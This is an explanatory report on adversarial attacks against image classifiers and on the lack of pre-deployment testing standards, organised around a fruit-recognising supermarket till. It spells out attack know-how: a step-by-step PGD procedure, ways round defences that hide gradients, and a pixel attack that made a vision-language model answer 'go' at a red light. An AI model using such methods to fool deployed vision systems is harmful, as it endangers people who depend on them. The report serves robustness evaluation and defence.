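# Adversarial testing of computer vision systems before deployment: the missing standard and its consequences

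## Background: how image classifiers are fooled and how they reach products

Computer vision software uses pictures to make decisions, such as which fruit is on a supermarket scale, what a road sign means or whether a face matches a passport. Most of it now runs on neural networks, which are long series of calculations whose constants developers have fitted to labelled example pictures. Developers usually judge these networks by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures that a network labels correctly. Clean accuracy doesn't measure how a network performs when somebody alters the picture, or the object in front of the camera, to cause a wrong answer. Adversarial testing means trying such alterations before a product goes on sale. For most uses, no rule states which alterations a developer has to try or how many wrong answers are too many.

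### What the networks compute

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers and returns one label from a fixed list. The list has 1,000 labels for networks trained on ImageNet, the picture collection used in much of the research on this subject. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in all. The network multiplies these numbers by constants called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step, and repeats this through many layers until it has one score per label. The softmax formula then converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the classifier returns the label with the highest number.

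An object detector has to locate things as well as name them. It proposes many rectangles (bounding boxes), gives each a label and a score, and drops those with low scores. This makes it harder to fool than an image classifier. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out that the attacker has to change the result in several boxes of different scales, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST.

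### The discovery of adversarial examples

People were finding ways to evade classifiers before deep learning took off. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. The turning point for deep image networks came in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched by computer for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce it. The search succeeded for every sample on all the networks they studied. In their best-known illustration, a network labels a column of altered photographs "ostrich", although a person can hardly tell them from the originals.

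They named such inputs adversarial examples. The term now covers any input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong, while a person would still judge it correctly. The definition includes human judgment because a model's failure is of no special interest when people would fail too. For example, no driver could read a road sign that a vandal had painted solid black.

Two further results in the same paper explain why researchers took the finding seriously. First, random noise so heavy that handwritten digits were barely readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, whereas crafted changes about one sixteenth as large left none. The networks therefore failed on particular changes that almost never arise by chance. Second, an attack designed against one network could fool another. When Szegedy and colleagues gave a small network with two hidden layers digits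 altered to fool five other classifiers, its error rate ranged from 2% to 48.1%, depending on the classifier targeted. Random noise of comparable size caused no errors. Examples carried over even between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

### Why tiny changes add up

Researchers first guessed that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are extremely non-linear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the networks are instead too linear, and that linear arithmetic on very many inputs is enough to produce these examples.

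Their argument is easiest to follow for a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose an attacker may move each input up or down by at most a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget and usually written ε (epsilon). The attacker raises the score most by increasing every input with a positive weight and decreasing every input with a negative weight. Each change then adds to the score, for a total increase of ε times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs.

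Now put in numbers. Take the 150,528 inputs of a 224 by 224 picture, assume an average weight size of 0.001, and set ε to 4/255, which is four steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Each input contributes only about 0.0000157. Together they contribute

150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.36.

In a two-label classifier that converts its score into a probability with the standard logistic function, a shift of that size can raise a label's probability from about 24% to about 76%. If each input instead moves by the same 4/255 but with a random sign, the contributions mostly cancel. Their expected sum is zero, and if every weight has size 0.001, the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, to about 0.006. The earlier shift is nearly 400 times as large, although both disturbances change every pixel by the same magnitude.

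The calculation also depends on the number of inputs. A thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, and the same weights and budget yield a worst-case shift of about 0.05. (If the average weight shrinks as inputs are added, the growth is slower than this comparison suggests.)

The account is exact for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and got an error rate of 1.6%. The worst-case change, with a much larger limit of 0.25 per pixel, raised it to 99%. For deep networks, they treated the network as if it were linear around each picture and moved every pixel one step in the harmful direction. One of their networks then misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Training on randomly disturbed digits barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on the altered digits with their correct labels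 cut the error rate to 17.9%. This method, called adversarial training, is still the standard defense.

The linear explanation has held up less well as a theory of deep networks. Many networks divide their possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one, and the explanation requires an image and its altered version to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the two lay in different regions, and that the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. Other researchers have proposed that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but mean nothing to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) traced the weakness to superposition, the packing of more features into a network's internal representation than it has dimensions.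 They controlled superposition directly in toy models, but in a realistic image network they showed only that adversarial training changes it. Elimadi (2026) connects the two ideas in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, arguing that adversarial training discards the fragile patterns, so fewer features have to share the representation. Gorton and Lewis write that there is no consensus on the mechanism.

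Adversarial training has not removed the problem either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained and attacked with the 4/255 budget used above. The best, Swin-L, labelled 79.7% of clean pictures correctly and 62.3% of attacked ones. The weakest, a ResNet-101, fell from 71.0% to 42.2%.

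### Who attacks, and with what

A test result means little unless the reader knows what the tester allowed the attacker to do. Security researchers record this in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources.

Take a supermarket till with a camera that recognises loose fruit and vegetables, and a shopper who would like mangoes to go through as onions. The goal here is one particular wrong label, which makes the attack targeted. A prankster who is content with any wrong label has an easier job. The rest depends on the shopper's means:

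- In a **white-box attack** the attacker can read the model's parameters. Our shopper has bought a second-hand till, copied the network file from it, and can calculate how each pixel affects each score.
- In a **black-box attack** the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or not even those. The shopper holds up one altered mango after another and watches the label on the screen. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such tries.
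- In a **transfer attack** the shopper never experiments on the till. They design the alteration at home on a free network and hope that it carries over, as the altered digits of 2013 did.
- A **physical attack** changes the scene in front of the camera. The shopper prints a sticker and puts it on the mango.

These categories overlap. Someone can design a sticker with or without full knowledge of the network, but either way it has to work despite changes in angle, distance and light, which don't affect a direct edit to an image's pixels. Researchers have nonetheless fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers and face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. A shopper is unlikely to have full knowledge of the network, known as white-box access, but testers assume it because it approximates the worst case and because developers already have that access to their own models.

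The budget is the least natural part of the threat model. In digital tests it is usually a cap on the change to each pixel, but for a sticker it might be an area, and for a black-box attacker a number of tries. The pixel cap is a rough proxy for whether a person would still classify the image correctly. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of their hardened networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. People largely agreed with one another. On the images generated from its own pairings, each network matched the human choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. Because the researchers searched for disagreement, these figures don't estimate everyday error rates. They do show that a network can resist small changes to a photograph and still distinguish lions from golden retrievers differently from the way people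 do.

### Fog is not an opponent

Cameras also face accidental disturbances, such as mist on the till's lens or glare from a plastic bag over the fruit. Engineers use "robustness" for resistance to both these disturbances and deliberate attacks, which causes confusion. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate the two formally. They define corruption robustness as average accuracy over disturbances such as fog, blur, snow and noise, in principle weighted by how often each occurs, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst small change tailored to the classifier. Their test set, ImageNet-C, tests corruption robustness with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each.

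The average is a suitable measure for mist, which occurs only on some days, but not for the shopper, who needs to find only one sticker that works and can then use it every week.

A good score for adversarial robustness is not evidence of natural robustness, or vice versa. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between the two for the same network design. Adversarial training helped models withstand attacks, while pretraining on more data helped them withstand natural disturbances. Which kind of robustness matters more depends on the use. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) contrast a self-driving car, where protection against attack is crucial, with an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus spreads, where it may hardly matter. They ask developers to state which aspect of performance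 has to stay stable and which disturbances it has to withstand.

### The model and the system around it

The attacks described so far target the model, which is the trained network on its own. The shopper faces a system that combines the network with a camera, a scale, a price list, some software rules and an attendant. An attack that fools the model may still fail if the attendant looks into the bag.

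But extra parts help only if they catch the right failures. An obvious rule for the till, calling the attendant whenever the network's confidence is low, would have missed the altered digits of Goodfellow and colleagues, which their network classified with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The surrounding software matters even more for vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on one open model, PaliGemma 2, which was shown a picture of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. Twenty rounds of white-box pixel adjustment changed its answer from "stop" to "go". Because these models aren't limited to a short fixed list of labels, the same procedure could also produce "eject", an answer that the designer of a driving system may never have planned for. The sticker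 version of the attack was far weaker. It needed pixel-perfect placement and would probably fail on a real street without further work. Attacks harm some open models much more than others. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), LLaVA lost up to 36 percentage points of accuracy on questions about images, while the loss for Llama 3.2 Vision levelled off at around 10.

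### From download to product

Few firms would train the till's network from scratch; most would start from a pretrained network that someone else has published. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) counted 17,011 models tagged for image classification and 3,461 for object detection on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and noted that some lack documentation of how they were trained. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), a study of open-source projects, found that developers use pretrained networks unchanged, fine-tune them, or reuse their inner layers for another task.

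The till maker would probably fine-tune the network, continuing its training on the company's own photographs of fruit. Engineers then convert the network to the format of the till's processor and often store its weights at lower precision, a step called quantisation. Finally, they connect it to the camera and the checkout software. A developer could run an attack test at any of these points, and each test would measure something different.

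The publisher of a downloaded network could run this test once for everyone, and there is good reason to want that. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) call models such as CLIP and DINO the bedrock of many industrial applications and show that one attack on the shared model disrupts several tasks built on it, from captioning to depth estimation. But the published network was not trained on the till's labels, so the test cannot show whether a mango will pass as an onion.

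After fine-tuning, the developer has the full parameters and can test the model on its real labels. According to Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, attacks built on the public network stay effective after fine-tuning, even when the attacker knows neither the product's task nor its data. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) extends this finding to targeted attacks, across ten training methods and three datasets. If the model does badly in testing, the developer can still harden it at this stage, with some loss of accuracy on clean images. One earlier defence that Lei and colleagues cite raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but cut clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, a loss that ordinary users would notice. They report avoiding most of this loss in their own experiments by running three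 networks side by side. Hardening is more difficult in some products. In PaliGemma, for instance, the image-reading part stays frozen, and *Dithering Defense* (2026) notes that adversarial training cannot reach it without retraining the whole model.

Quantisation, a form of compression, lowers a network's numerical precision, so a model quantised after testing differs slightly from the one the developer tested. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) cites experiments in which lower-precision networks were more robust to attacks but less robust to natural corruption. Tests run before compression could therefore underestimate or overestimate the robustness of the shipped model.

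Testing on the finished till is the slowest and most expensive option, since somebody has to print stickers and hold up fruit under shop lighting. It is also the only option that includes the effect of the scale and the attendant. A failure found here may send the developer back to fine-tuning, and any later update to the network may make the results out of date.

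## How researchers measure robustness to attack

Researchers usually measure a network's resistance to attack by its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly after the strongest attack the test allows. Developers can compare this with its clean accuracy, the share it labels correctly when the images haven't been altered. Researchers can't compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, so they estimate it by attacking the network as hard as they can. Most disputes in the field are about whether the attacks were strong enough and changed the images in the right way.

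### The definition and the estimate

Take a network f and n test pictures, where picture xᵢ has the correct label yᵢ. A budget of ε lets the attacker replace xᵢ with any picture x′ in which no colour value differs from the original by more than ε. The exact robust accuracy is then

RA(ε) = (number of pictures for which f(x′) = yᵢ for *every* allowed x′) / n.

At ε = 0 the only allowed picture is the original, so the formula gives clean accuracy. At larger budgets there are too many allowed pictures to check every one. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a 32-by-32 thumbnail can change by up to eight brightness steps in either direction, each value has up to 17 possible levels, which makes up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed pictures.

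The tester therefore runs an attack A that searches this space and returns one altered picture, A(xᵢ), and calculates

RA_A(ε) = (number of pictures for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ) / n.

This estimate can never be lower than the exact value, but it can be far higher if the attack searches badly. A low score comes with its own proof, namely the altered pictures. A high score may mean that the network is robust or that the attack was feeble. (Mathematical guarantees can put a floor under the exact value for some networks.)

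### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Madry and colleagues made the field's main attack in 2018. For a picture of a mango, this white-box attack works as follows:

1. Copy the picture and shift each colour value by a random amount within the budget.
2. Feed the copy to the network and compute the loss, a number that grows as the network gives "mango" a lower probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability.
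3. Work backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each colour value rose slightly.
4. Move every value by a fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
5. Return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted level. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

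In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y))),

where "clip" stands for step 5. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer here.)

Suppose one colour value is 100 in the original, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The random start puts it at 103. Three upward steps would take it to 109, so the projection brings it back to 108. The other pixels have also changed by then, so the gradient for this one may have changed sign, in which case the next step lowers the value to 106. The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the whole budget in a single step, so it cannot make this kind of correction.

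The tester chooses PGD's step size, number of rounds and loss, and a poor choice makes the network look more robust than it is. For example, if a network gives "mango" a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the loss to zero, the gradient is also zero, and the attack has no direction to move in.

### Four attacks in a row

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 so that testers would not have to make these choices themselves. It combines four attacks that need no tuning. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* The attacks run one after another, and each receives only the pictures on which the earlier ones failed. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail. The table illustrates this rule with invented counts for 1,000 pictures.

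| Stage | How it works | Pictures tried | Newly wrong | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | The network labels the unaltered pictures | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |
| APGD-CE | PGD with a step size that adjusts itself | 920 | 300 | 620 |
| APGD-T | The same search with a different loss, aimed at one wrong label after another | 620 | 40 | 580 |
| FAB-T | Looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label | 580 | 2 | 578 |
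| Square | Alters random square blocks and keeps the alterations that help | 578 | 1 | 577 |

The robust accuracy is 577/1,000, or 57.7%. This counts the 80 pictures that the network got wrong without any attack as failures. When a report gives an "attack success rate" instead, it leaves those pictures out. Here the attacks succeeded on 343 of the remaining 920 pictures on which they were tried, or 37.3%, while the network got 42.3% of all pictures wrong.

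The attacks differ, so one may succeed where another fails. APGD-T replaces cross-entropy with a difference between two of the network's scores, divided by the spread among its highest scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves that ratio unchanged, so an overconfident network's inflated scores alone don't flatten the gradient. Square is a black-box attack and uses no gradient. APGD-T needs at least four labels, so it cannot run on a network that only classifies whether two faces match.

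A small test shows how extra attacks can lower a network's robustness score. In the instructions for their *RobustBench* software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test one hardened network on 50 pictures. It labels 46 correctly without an attack and 29 under plain PGD, a robust accuracy of 58%. With the same network, pictures and budget, APGD-CE reduces the number correct to 27, and an untargeted relative of APGD-T fools the network on one more, lowering robust accuracy to 52%.

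### RobustBench and its rules

RobustBench is a public ranking of networks by their robust accuracy. Croce and his co-workers set it up because more than 3,000 papers on the subject had left it unclear which defences worked. Its best-known list uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and allows attacks to change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The limit for ImageNet is 4/255. Another CIFAR-10 list limits the overall size of the change instead, and separate lists cover natural corruptions such as fog.

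The maintainers don't accept every defence. They require that a network

- has gradients that are not generally zero, which rules out a defence that rounds the pixel values first;
- gives the same output every time for the same picture, which rules out defences that add random noise;
- doesn't run an optimisation loop while it classifies, as some methods do to clean up a picture.

Croce and colleagues explain that defences of these kinds, except those with provable guarantees, often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. The restrictions allow one fixed attack to give a fair estimate for every entry, but they also exclude things that real products do. For example, image compression includes a rounding step, so a till that compressed its photographs before classifying them would break the first rule, and its developer would need a different test.

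### The scores, and what robustness costs

By April 2026, the CIFAR-10 list held 98 entries and one ordinary network for comparison. These figures come from RobustBench, which also published the older list used for the late-2020 leader.

| CIFAR-10 network, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
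| Leader in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best WideResNet-28-10, April 2026 | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| MixedNUTS, a combination of two networks | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Leader in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The ordinary network labels almost 95% of clean pictures correctly but fails on every attacked one. The best hardened network still fails on more than a quarter of attacked pictures. Progress has slowed, with the top score rising by about 22 percentage points between the 2018 network and late 2020 but by fewer than eight points in the following five years. The current leading network trained on 300 million computer-generated images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

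Hardening a network lowers its accuracy on clean pictures, a loss researchers call the robustness-accuracy trade-off. The fairest comparison in the table is between the two WideResNet-28-10 networks, which have the same design. Hardening lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points there. MixedNUTS is more accurate on clean pictures than the ordinary network in the table, but it combines an ordinary network and a robust one that are both much larger. Its higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that it escapes the trade-off.

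Robustness reduces accuracy more on harder problems. With 100 classes instead of ten, the RobustBench leader reaches 75.22% on clean pictures and 42.66% under attack. On ImageNet, *Generalist++* (2025) reports 64.02% clean accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network that gets about 76% with ordinary training. A wider network reached 68.46% in the same experiments. *Generalist++* also notes that the amount of computation required limits adversarial training on data of this size. The top of RobustBench's ImageNet list is less varied than it looks. When Reznik and colleagues consulted it in February 2025, seven of the top 24 entries were Swin-L, another network called ConvNeXt-L, their smaller variants, or models built on one of the two.

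Adversarial training can reduce accuracy in ways that tests on clean images don't show. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on images with the heaviest simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in that test set, but a developer whose system must work on foggy roads would want to know about this exception.

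### Defences that hid their gradients

Many published defences have scored well because the attack used to test them failed. The most common cause is a hidden gradient, also known as gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Suppose a developer rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network sees it. A very slight change to a pixel usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. PGD never moves from its random starting point, and the tester records a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy. The network isn't much safer, because an attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there and apply the resulting change to the real system.

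Athalye, Carlini and Wagner catalogued this failure in 2018. Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART* that they broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. The tester studies how the defence works, decides which part would stop a standard attack, and writes an attack that gets round that part.

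When Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended networks with AutoAttack, they also found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. Four of these defences, from 2019 and 2020, are still at the bottom of the RobustBench list, with scores between 0% and 1.35%, practically the same as a network with no defence.

These mistakes also appear in recent work. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to clean up a picture before the network classifies it. By Talluri's account, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests of the method had computed its gradients incorrectly and tried too few random draws, and that its robustness collapsed once they corrected both errors. Developers can also hide gradients by accident. Another group found that this happened with TRADES, a popular form of adversarial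 training, under certain combinations of ordinary training settings.

AutoAttack can be fooled as well. RobustBench lists the AutoAttack score beside the best-known one, and the two sometimes disagree:

- A network called MeanSparse would lead the CIFAR-10 list with 75.28%, but an attack that bypasses its gradient-blocking part gets 73.10%, which puts it second.
- A defence based on differential equations drops from 71.28% to 64.20% when the testers add pictures designed on a related network.
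- k-Winners-Take-All, from 2020, drops from 18.50% to 7.40% with more random restarts. An adaptive attack on a different network with the same defence left only 0.16%.

A fixed attack is repeatable but can miss weaknesses that a specialist would find. Adaptive attacks find more of them, but as Croce and colleagues point out, they take a lot of time and are by definition not standardised, so two competent testers might return different scores for the same product. Automating the specialist's work has proved difficult so far. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues in which the best AI agent broke 75% of defences rewritten as tidy exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. A stronger language model broke 54% and 21% respectively. Those agents are now well over a year old, so current ones may do better.

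### Is the attack unrealistically strong?

Lorenz and colleagues object that AutoAttack is too strong, whereas the problem so far has been weak attacks. They argue that at a perturbation size of 8/255 it alters images so heavily that a simple filter would detect them, and that developers can learn little about practical risk from a benchmark built on it.

To test this, they built a detector that uses a Fourier transform to separate a picture into coarse and fine patterns, then looks for traces of an attack. They calculated each attack's final success rate by multiplying the share of pictures on which it succeeded by the share of attacked pictures that the detector missed. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled an ordinary network every time, but a version of the detector that used only the picture caught every attack, so the final success rate was zero. Two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner,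 look for the smallest change that works instead of changing the picture as much as a fixed limit allows. They also fooled the network every time, but the same detector missed 53% of DeepFool's pictures and 43% of Carlini-Wagner's.

They also object that CIFAR-10 pictures are very small, since an attack's traces are easier to find in larger ones. With ImageNet pictures shrunk to different sizes, the share of AutoAttack pictures that both fooled the network and escaped the detector was 11% at 32 pixels a side, 4.3% at 64 and 0.7% at 128. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes an image classifier well behaved, cites these objections among its reasons for using a milder combination of attacks. Another reason it gives is that AutoAttack pushed nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which left little difference between them to measure.

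The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Lorenz and colleagues draw. In their tests at a smaller budget of 1/255, AutoAttack still fooled the ordinary ImageNet networks on at least 98% of pictures at every size, and the detector that used only the picture missed about half of the attacks, which is no better than guessing. A version that also used the network's internal signals missed only 6% to 7%. But none of the attacks was designed to evade either detector, as an adaptive attack would be.

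The published scores imply that about 7% of the CIFAR-10 detector's alarms at 8/255 were false. If the test set contained equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, the detector flagged roughly one clean picture in 13. At that rate, most alarms in a shop where nearly every customer is honest would be false, and the attendant would soon switch the detector off.

Researchers have good reason to report robustness at several perturbation budgets, because the ranking of two networks can change with the budget. A score measured at 8/255 also gives little information about whether an attacker could succeed with only 1/255.

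### The attack software matters too

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ranked attacks instead of networks, the reverse of the usual test. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and gradient calculations combined per picture, so that none could win just by using more computing time.

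Their measure starts from a curve that plots robust accuracy against the budget. The better the attack, the faster the curve falls and the smaller the area beneath it. They also built a reference curve by taking, for each picture, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. An attack's optimality is

(box − area under its own curve) / (box − area under the reference curve),

where the box is clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. Say that clean accuracy is 0.9 and the reference curve reaches zero at 16 brightness steps, so the box is 14.4. If the area under the reference curve is 4.4 and the area under some other attack's curve is 6.9, that attack's optimality is 7.5/10, or 75%. The researchers average this figure over the networks to get the final ranking.

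When changes to each colour value were limited, the self-adjusting attacks in AutoAttack scored highest on CIFAR-10, with 97.6% for the targeted version and 97.5% for the other. The best available version of the one-step method scored about 62.9%. No attack reached 100%, which supports the practice of combining several.

More worryingly, copies of the same attack can score very differently. With a limit on the sum of all the changes, the original code for APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in ART, a widely used testing library, scored about 26%. ART restarts the search five times by default and the original once, so ART's version reached the 2,000-use cap before it had explored small changes. With a limit on each colour value, the gap was smaller, 97.5% against 77.5%. Part of the difference comes from the cap, and a tester with unlimited computing time might see less of it.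 Original code isn't always better. On ImageNet, with a limit on each value, it scored 39.1% and a rewritten version 97%, because the two used different losses by default.

The researchers also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a shorter summary, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that somebody could certify a network as robust using a poor attack and leave its users exposed to a better one. Optimality doesn't convert directly into percentage points of robust accuracy, so these results can't be used to calculate how much a given library would overstate a given product's robustness. They do mean that "tested with APGD" is incomplete without the software version and its settings.

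### Changes of a different shape

A network that resists one kind of change to an image may fail against another. Hardening it against small changes to every pixel may not help when an attacker makes larger changes to fewer pixels. Talluri's AUTO-ART, an open-source testing tool, runs attacks under several limits on how the image can be changed and reports the worst result as well as the average.

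For ten hardened networks from the CIFAR-10 list, the average score across the different limits was 12.3 percentage points below the usual score, and the worst-case score was 23.5 points below it. Every network scored lowest when the limit was on the sum of the changes. A drop is believable, and Talluri cites a larger 2023 benchmark, with 16 networks and nine attacks, in which the worst case was below random guessing. The exact figures deserve less trust, because AUTO-ART is a preprint by one independent researcher and three of the ten networks carry labels that don't match their RobustBench scores. The abstract also gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst case, but in the results that gap is 11.2. The size of any such drop also depends on how much change the tester allows under each limit, since there is no natural way to equate a small change to every pixel with a large change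 to a few.

AUTO-ART also includes a quick screening score, which measures how clearly a network separates its classes internally. It ranked the ten networks in much the same order as AutoAttack. Talluri reports that the score takes about 12 seconds of computing per network, against 360 for AutoAttack, but elsewhere in the paper AutoAttack takes 5,420 seconds on the largest network, so the claimed thirtyfold speedup is uncertain. Talluri set the thresholds on these same ten networks, so they may not carry over to a fruit classifier.

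Talluri offers incentives as a plausible explanation for the long run of inflated scores, but did not measure their effect. People who propose a defence usually choose which attacks to test it against and which average to report. Honest errors in difficult code could also account for some of the inflation, though the re-tests mostly lowered scores. A vendor that tests its own till would have the same freedom and more money at stake.

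### Stickers, signs and the rest of the till

All the scores in this section come from attacks that edit a digital picture before a classifier labels it. The shopper with the altered mango can't do that. To use a budget of 4/255, they would need to control every pixel the camera records, including those that show the counter. They could attach a sticker, but the test doesn't allow changes that large. A sticker covering 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-by-224 picture takes up only 2% of the area, but it may change some of those pixels by 200 brightness steps or more, and an attendant would still see a mango. A developer therefore can't tell from a network's score at 4/255 whether the sticker would work, or whether a projected light or a few strips of tape on a road sign would.

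Object detectors need a different score because robust accuracy assumes one correct label per picture. A detector returns several boxes, and an attacker might shift, relabel or remove any of them. Missing a pedestrian is a worse failure than labelling a parked car as a van, but a score that counts each picture as right or wrong doesn't distinguish between them. AttackBench covers only image classifiers. In 2020 the RobustBench maintainers wrote that they had started with limits on pixel changes because researchers had studied these most, and that they planned to extend the benchmark to other kinds of change. They have since added natural corruptions.

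The scores also measure only the network and leave out the rest of the till. The till's software might destroy the attack by shrinking and compressing the picture, or strengthen the attack by cropping the picture around the sticker. To measure these effects, a tester has to attack the assembled product and count wrong charges instead of wrong labels.

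## What is missing before deployment, and what developers test now

A developer could attack a finished till before selling it and count how often it registers a mango with a sticker on it as an onion. Tests and written guidance exist, but in most uses the developer is free to skip this step.

### Five parts of a required test

A required attack test needs five things:

- a test method, with instructions precise enough that two laboratories would get similar results on the same product;
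- a threat model suited to the use, which for the till means a shopper who can attach a sticker but can't edit the camera's pixels;
- an acceptance criterion, such as no more than two wrong charges in 100 attempts;
- a legal duty to run the test and pass it before sale;
- a check by someone other than the developer, who either runs the test or has enough access to verify the result.

A bad product can reach the market if any one of these is missing. If the law requires a test but sets no criterion, a developer can run the test, file a very poor score and still sell the till. If the law sets a criterion but no method, the developer can test with weak attack software. AttackBench showed that even implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength.

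*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list of what a robustness test has to specify: the system, its expected behaviour, the disturbances, the procedure and the acceptance criteria. The list doesn't include a legal duty because the paper is about how to conduct an audit, not who has to have one.

They also drew 43 requirements for such audits from 74 earlier studies and asked researchers and practitioners to rate them. At least three quarters of respondents agreed with 41 of the 43, including standard metrics, independent review and thresholds suited to each field of use. (Two industries can use the same metrics and set different thresholds.) The survey is weaker evidence than it appears. Only 143 of the 1,720 people invited replied, and 128 replies were usable. The researchers found many of the people they invited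 by searching a code-sharing site for phrases such as "adversarial robustness", so the sample probably favours people who already care about the subject. The ratings also record what respondents think an audit should contain, which may differ greatly from what their employers do.

How thoroughly an outside auditor can test a system depends on access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish auditors who can only query a system, those who can also read its parameters, and those who can also see its code, documents and internal test results. An auditor who can only query the till could run just one of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square.

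### Four hard cases

The definition is easier to judge when applied to things that look like a required test.

| Case | Test method | Threat model suited to the use | Acceptance criterion | Legal duty | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public leaderboard (RobustBench) | Yes | Not for a till | No | No | Partly |
| Voluntary code | If its drafters include one | If its drafters include one | If its drafters include one | No | If its drafters include one |
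| Internal red team | The company decides | The company decides | The company decides | No | No |
| Crash test for approving a new car in the EU | Yes | Yes, but for accidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

RobustBench has a precise method, and outsiders can repeat its attacks, but it ranks networks without setting a pass mark. A lawmaker could set one and require networks to meet it, but the test would still not cover the shopper's sticker.

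A voluntary code could contain everything except the legal duty. If a supermarket chain writes such a code into its purchase contracts, a court can enforce it against the chain's suppliers, and for that chain the effect may be much the same as a law. But another company can still sell an untested till to a different shop, so a private contract doesn't count as a legal duty here.

An internal red team is a group of employees who attack their own company's product. They may find more flaws than any fixed test would, since they know the product and can tailor attacks to it, but they also work for the company that wants to sell it. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that practices built around tools such as red teaming did more to make developers' safety claims acceptable than the tools' capabilities did. They write about general-purpose systems such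 as large language models, whose trustworthiness they say developers can test only imperfectly. Their concern also applies to a till maker if customers hear that a red team has examined the product but not what the team tried or found.

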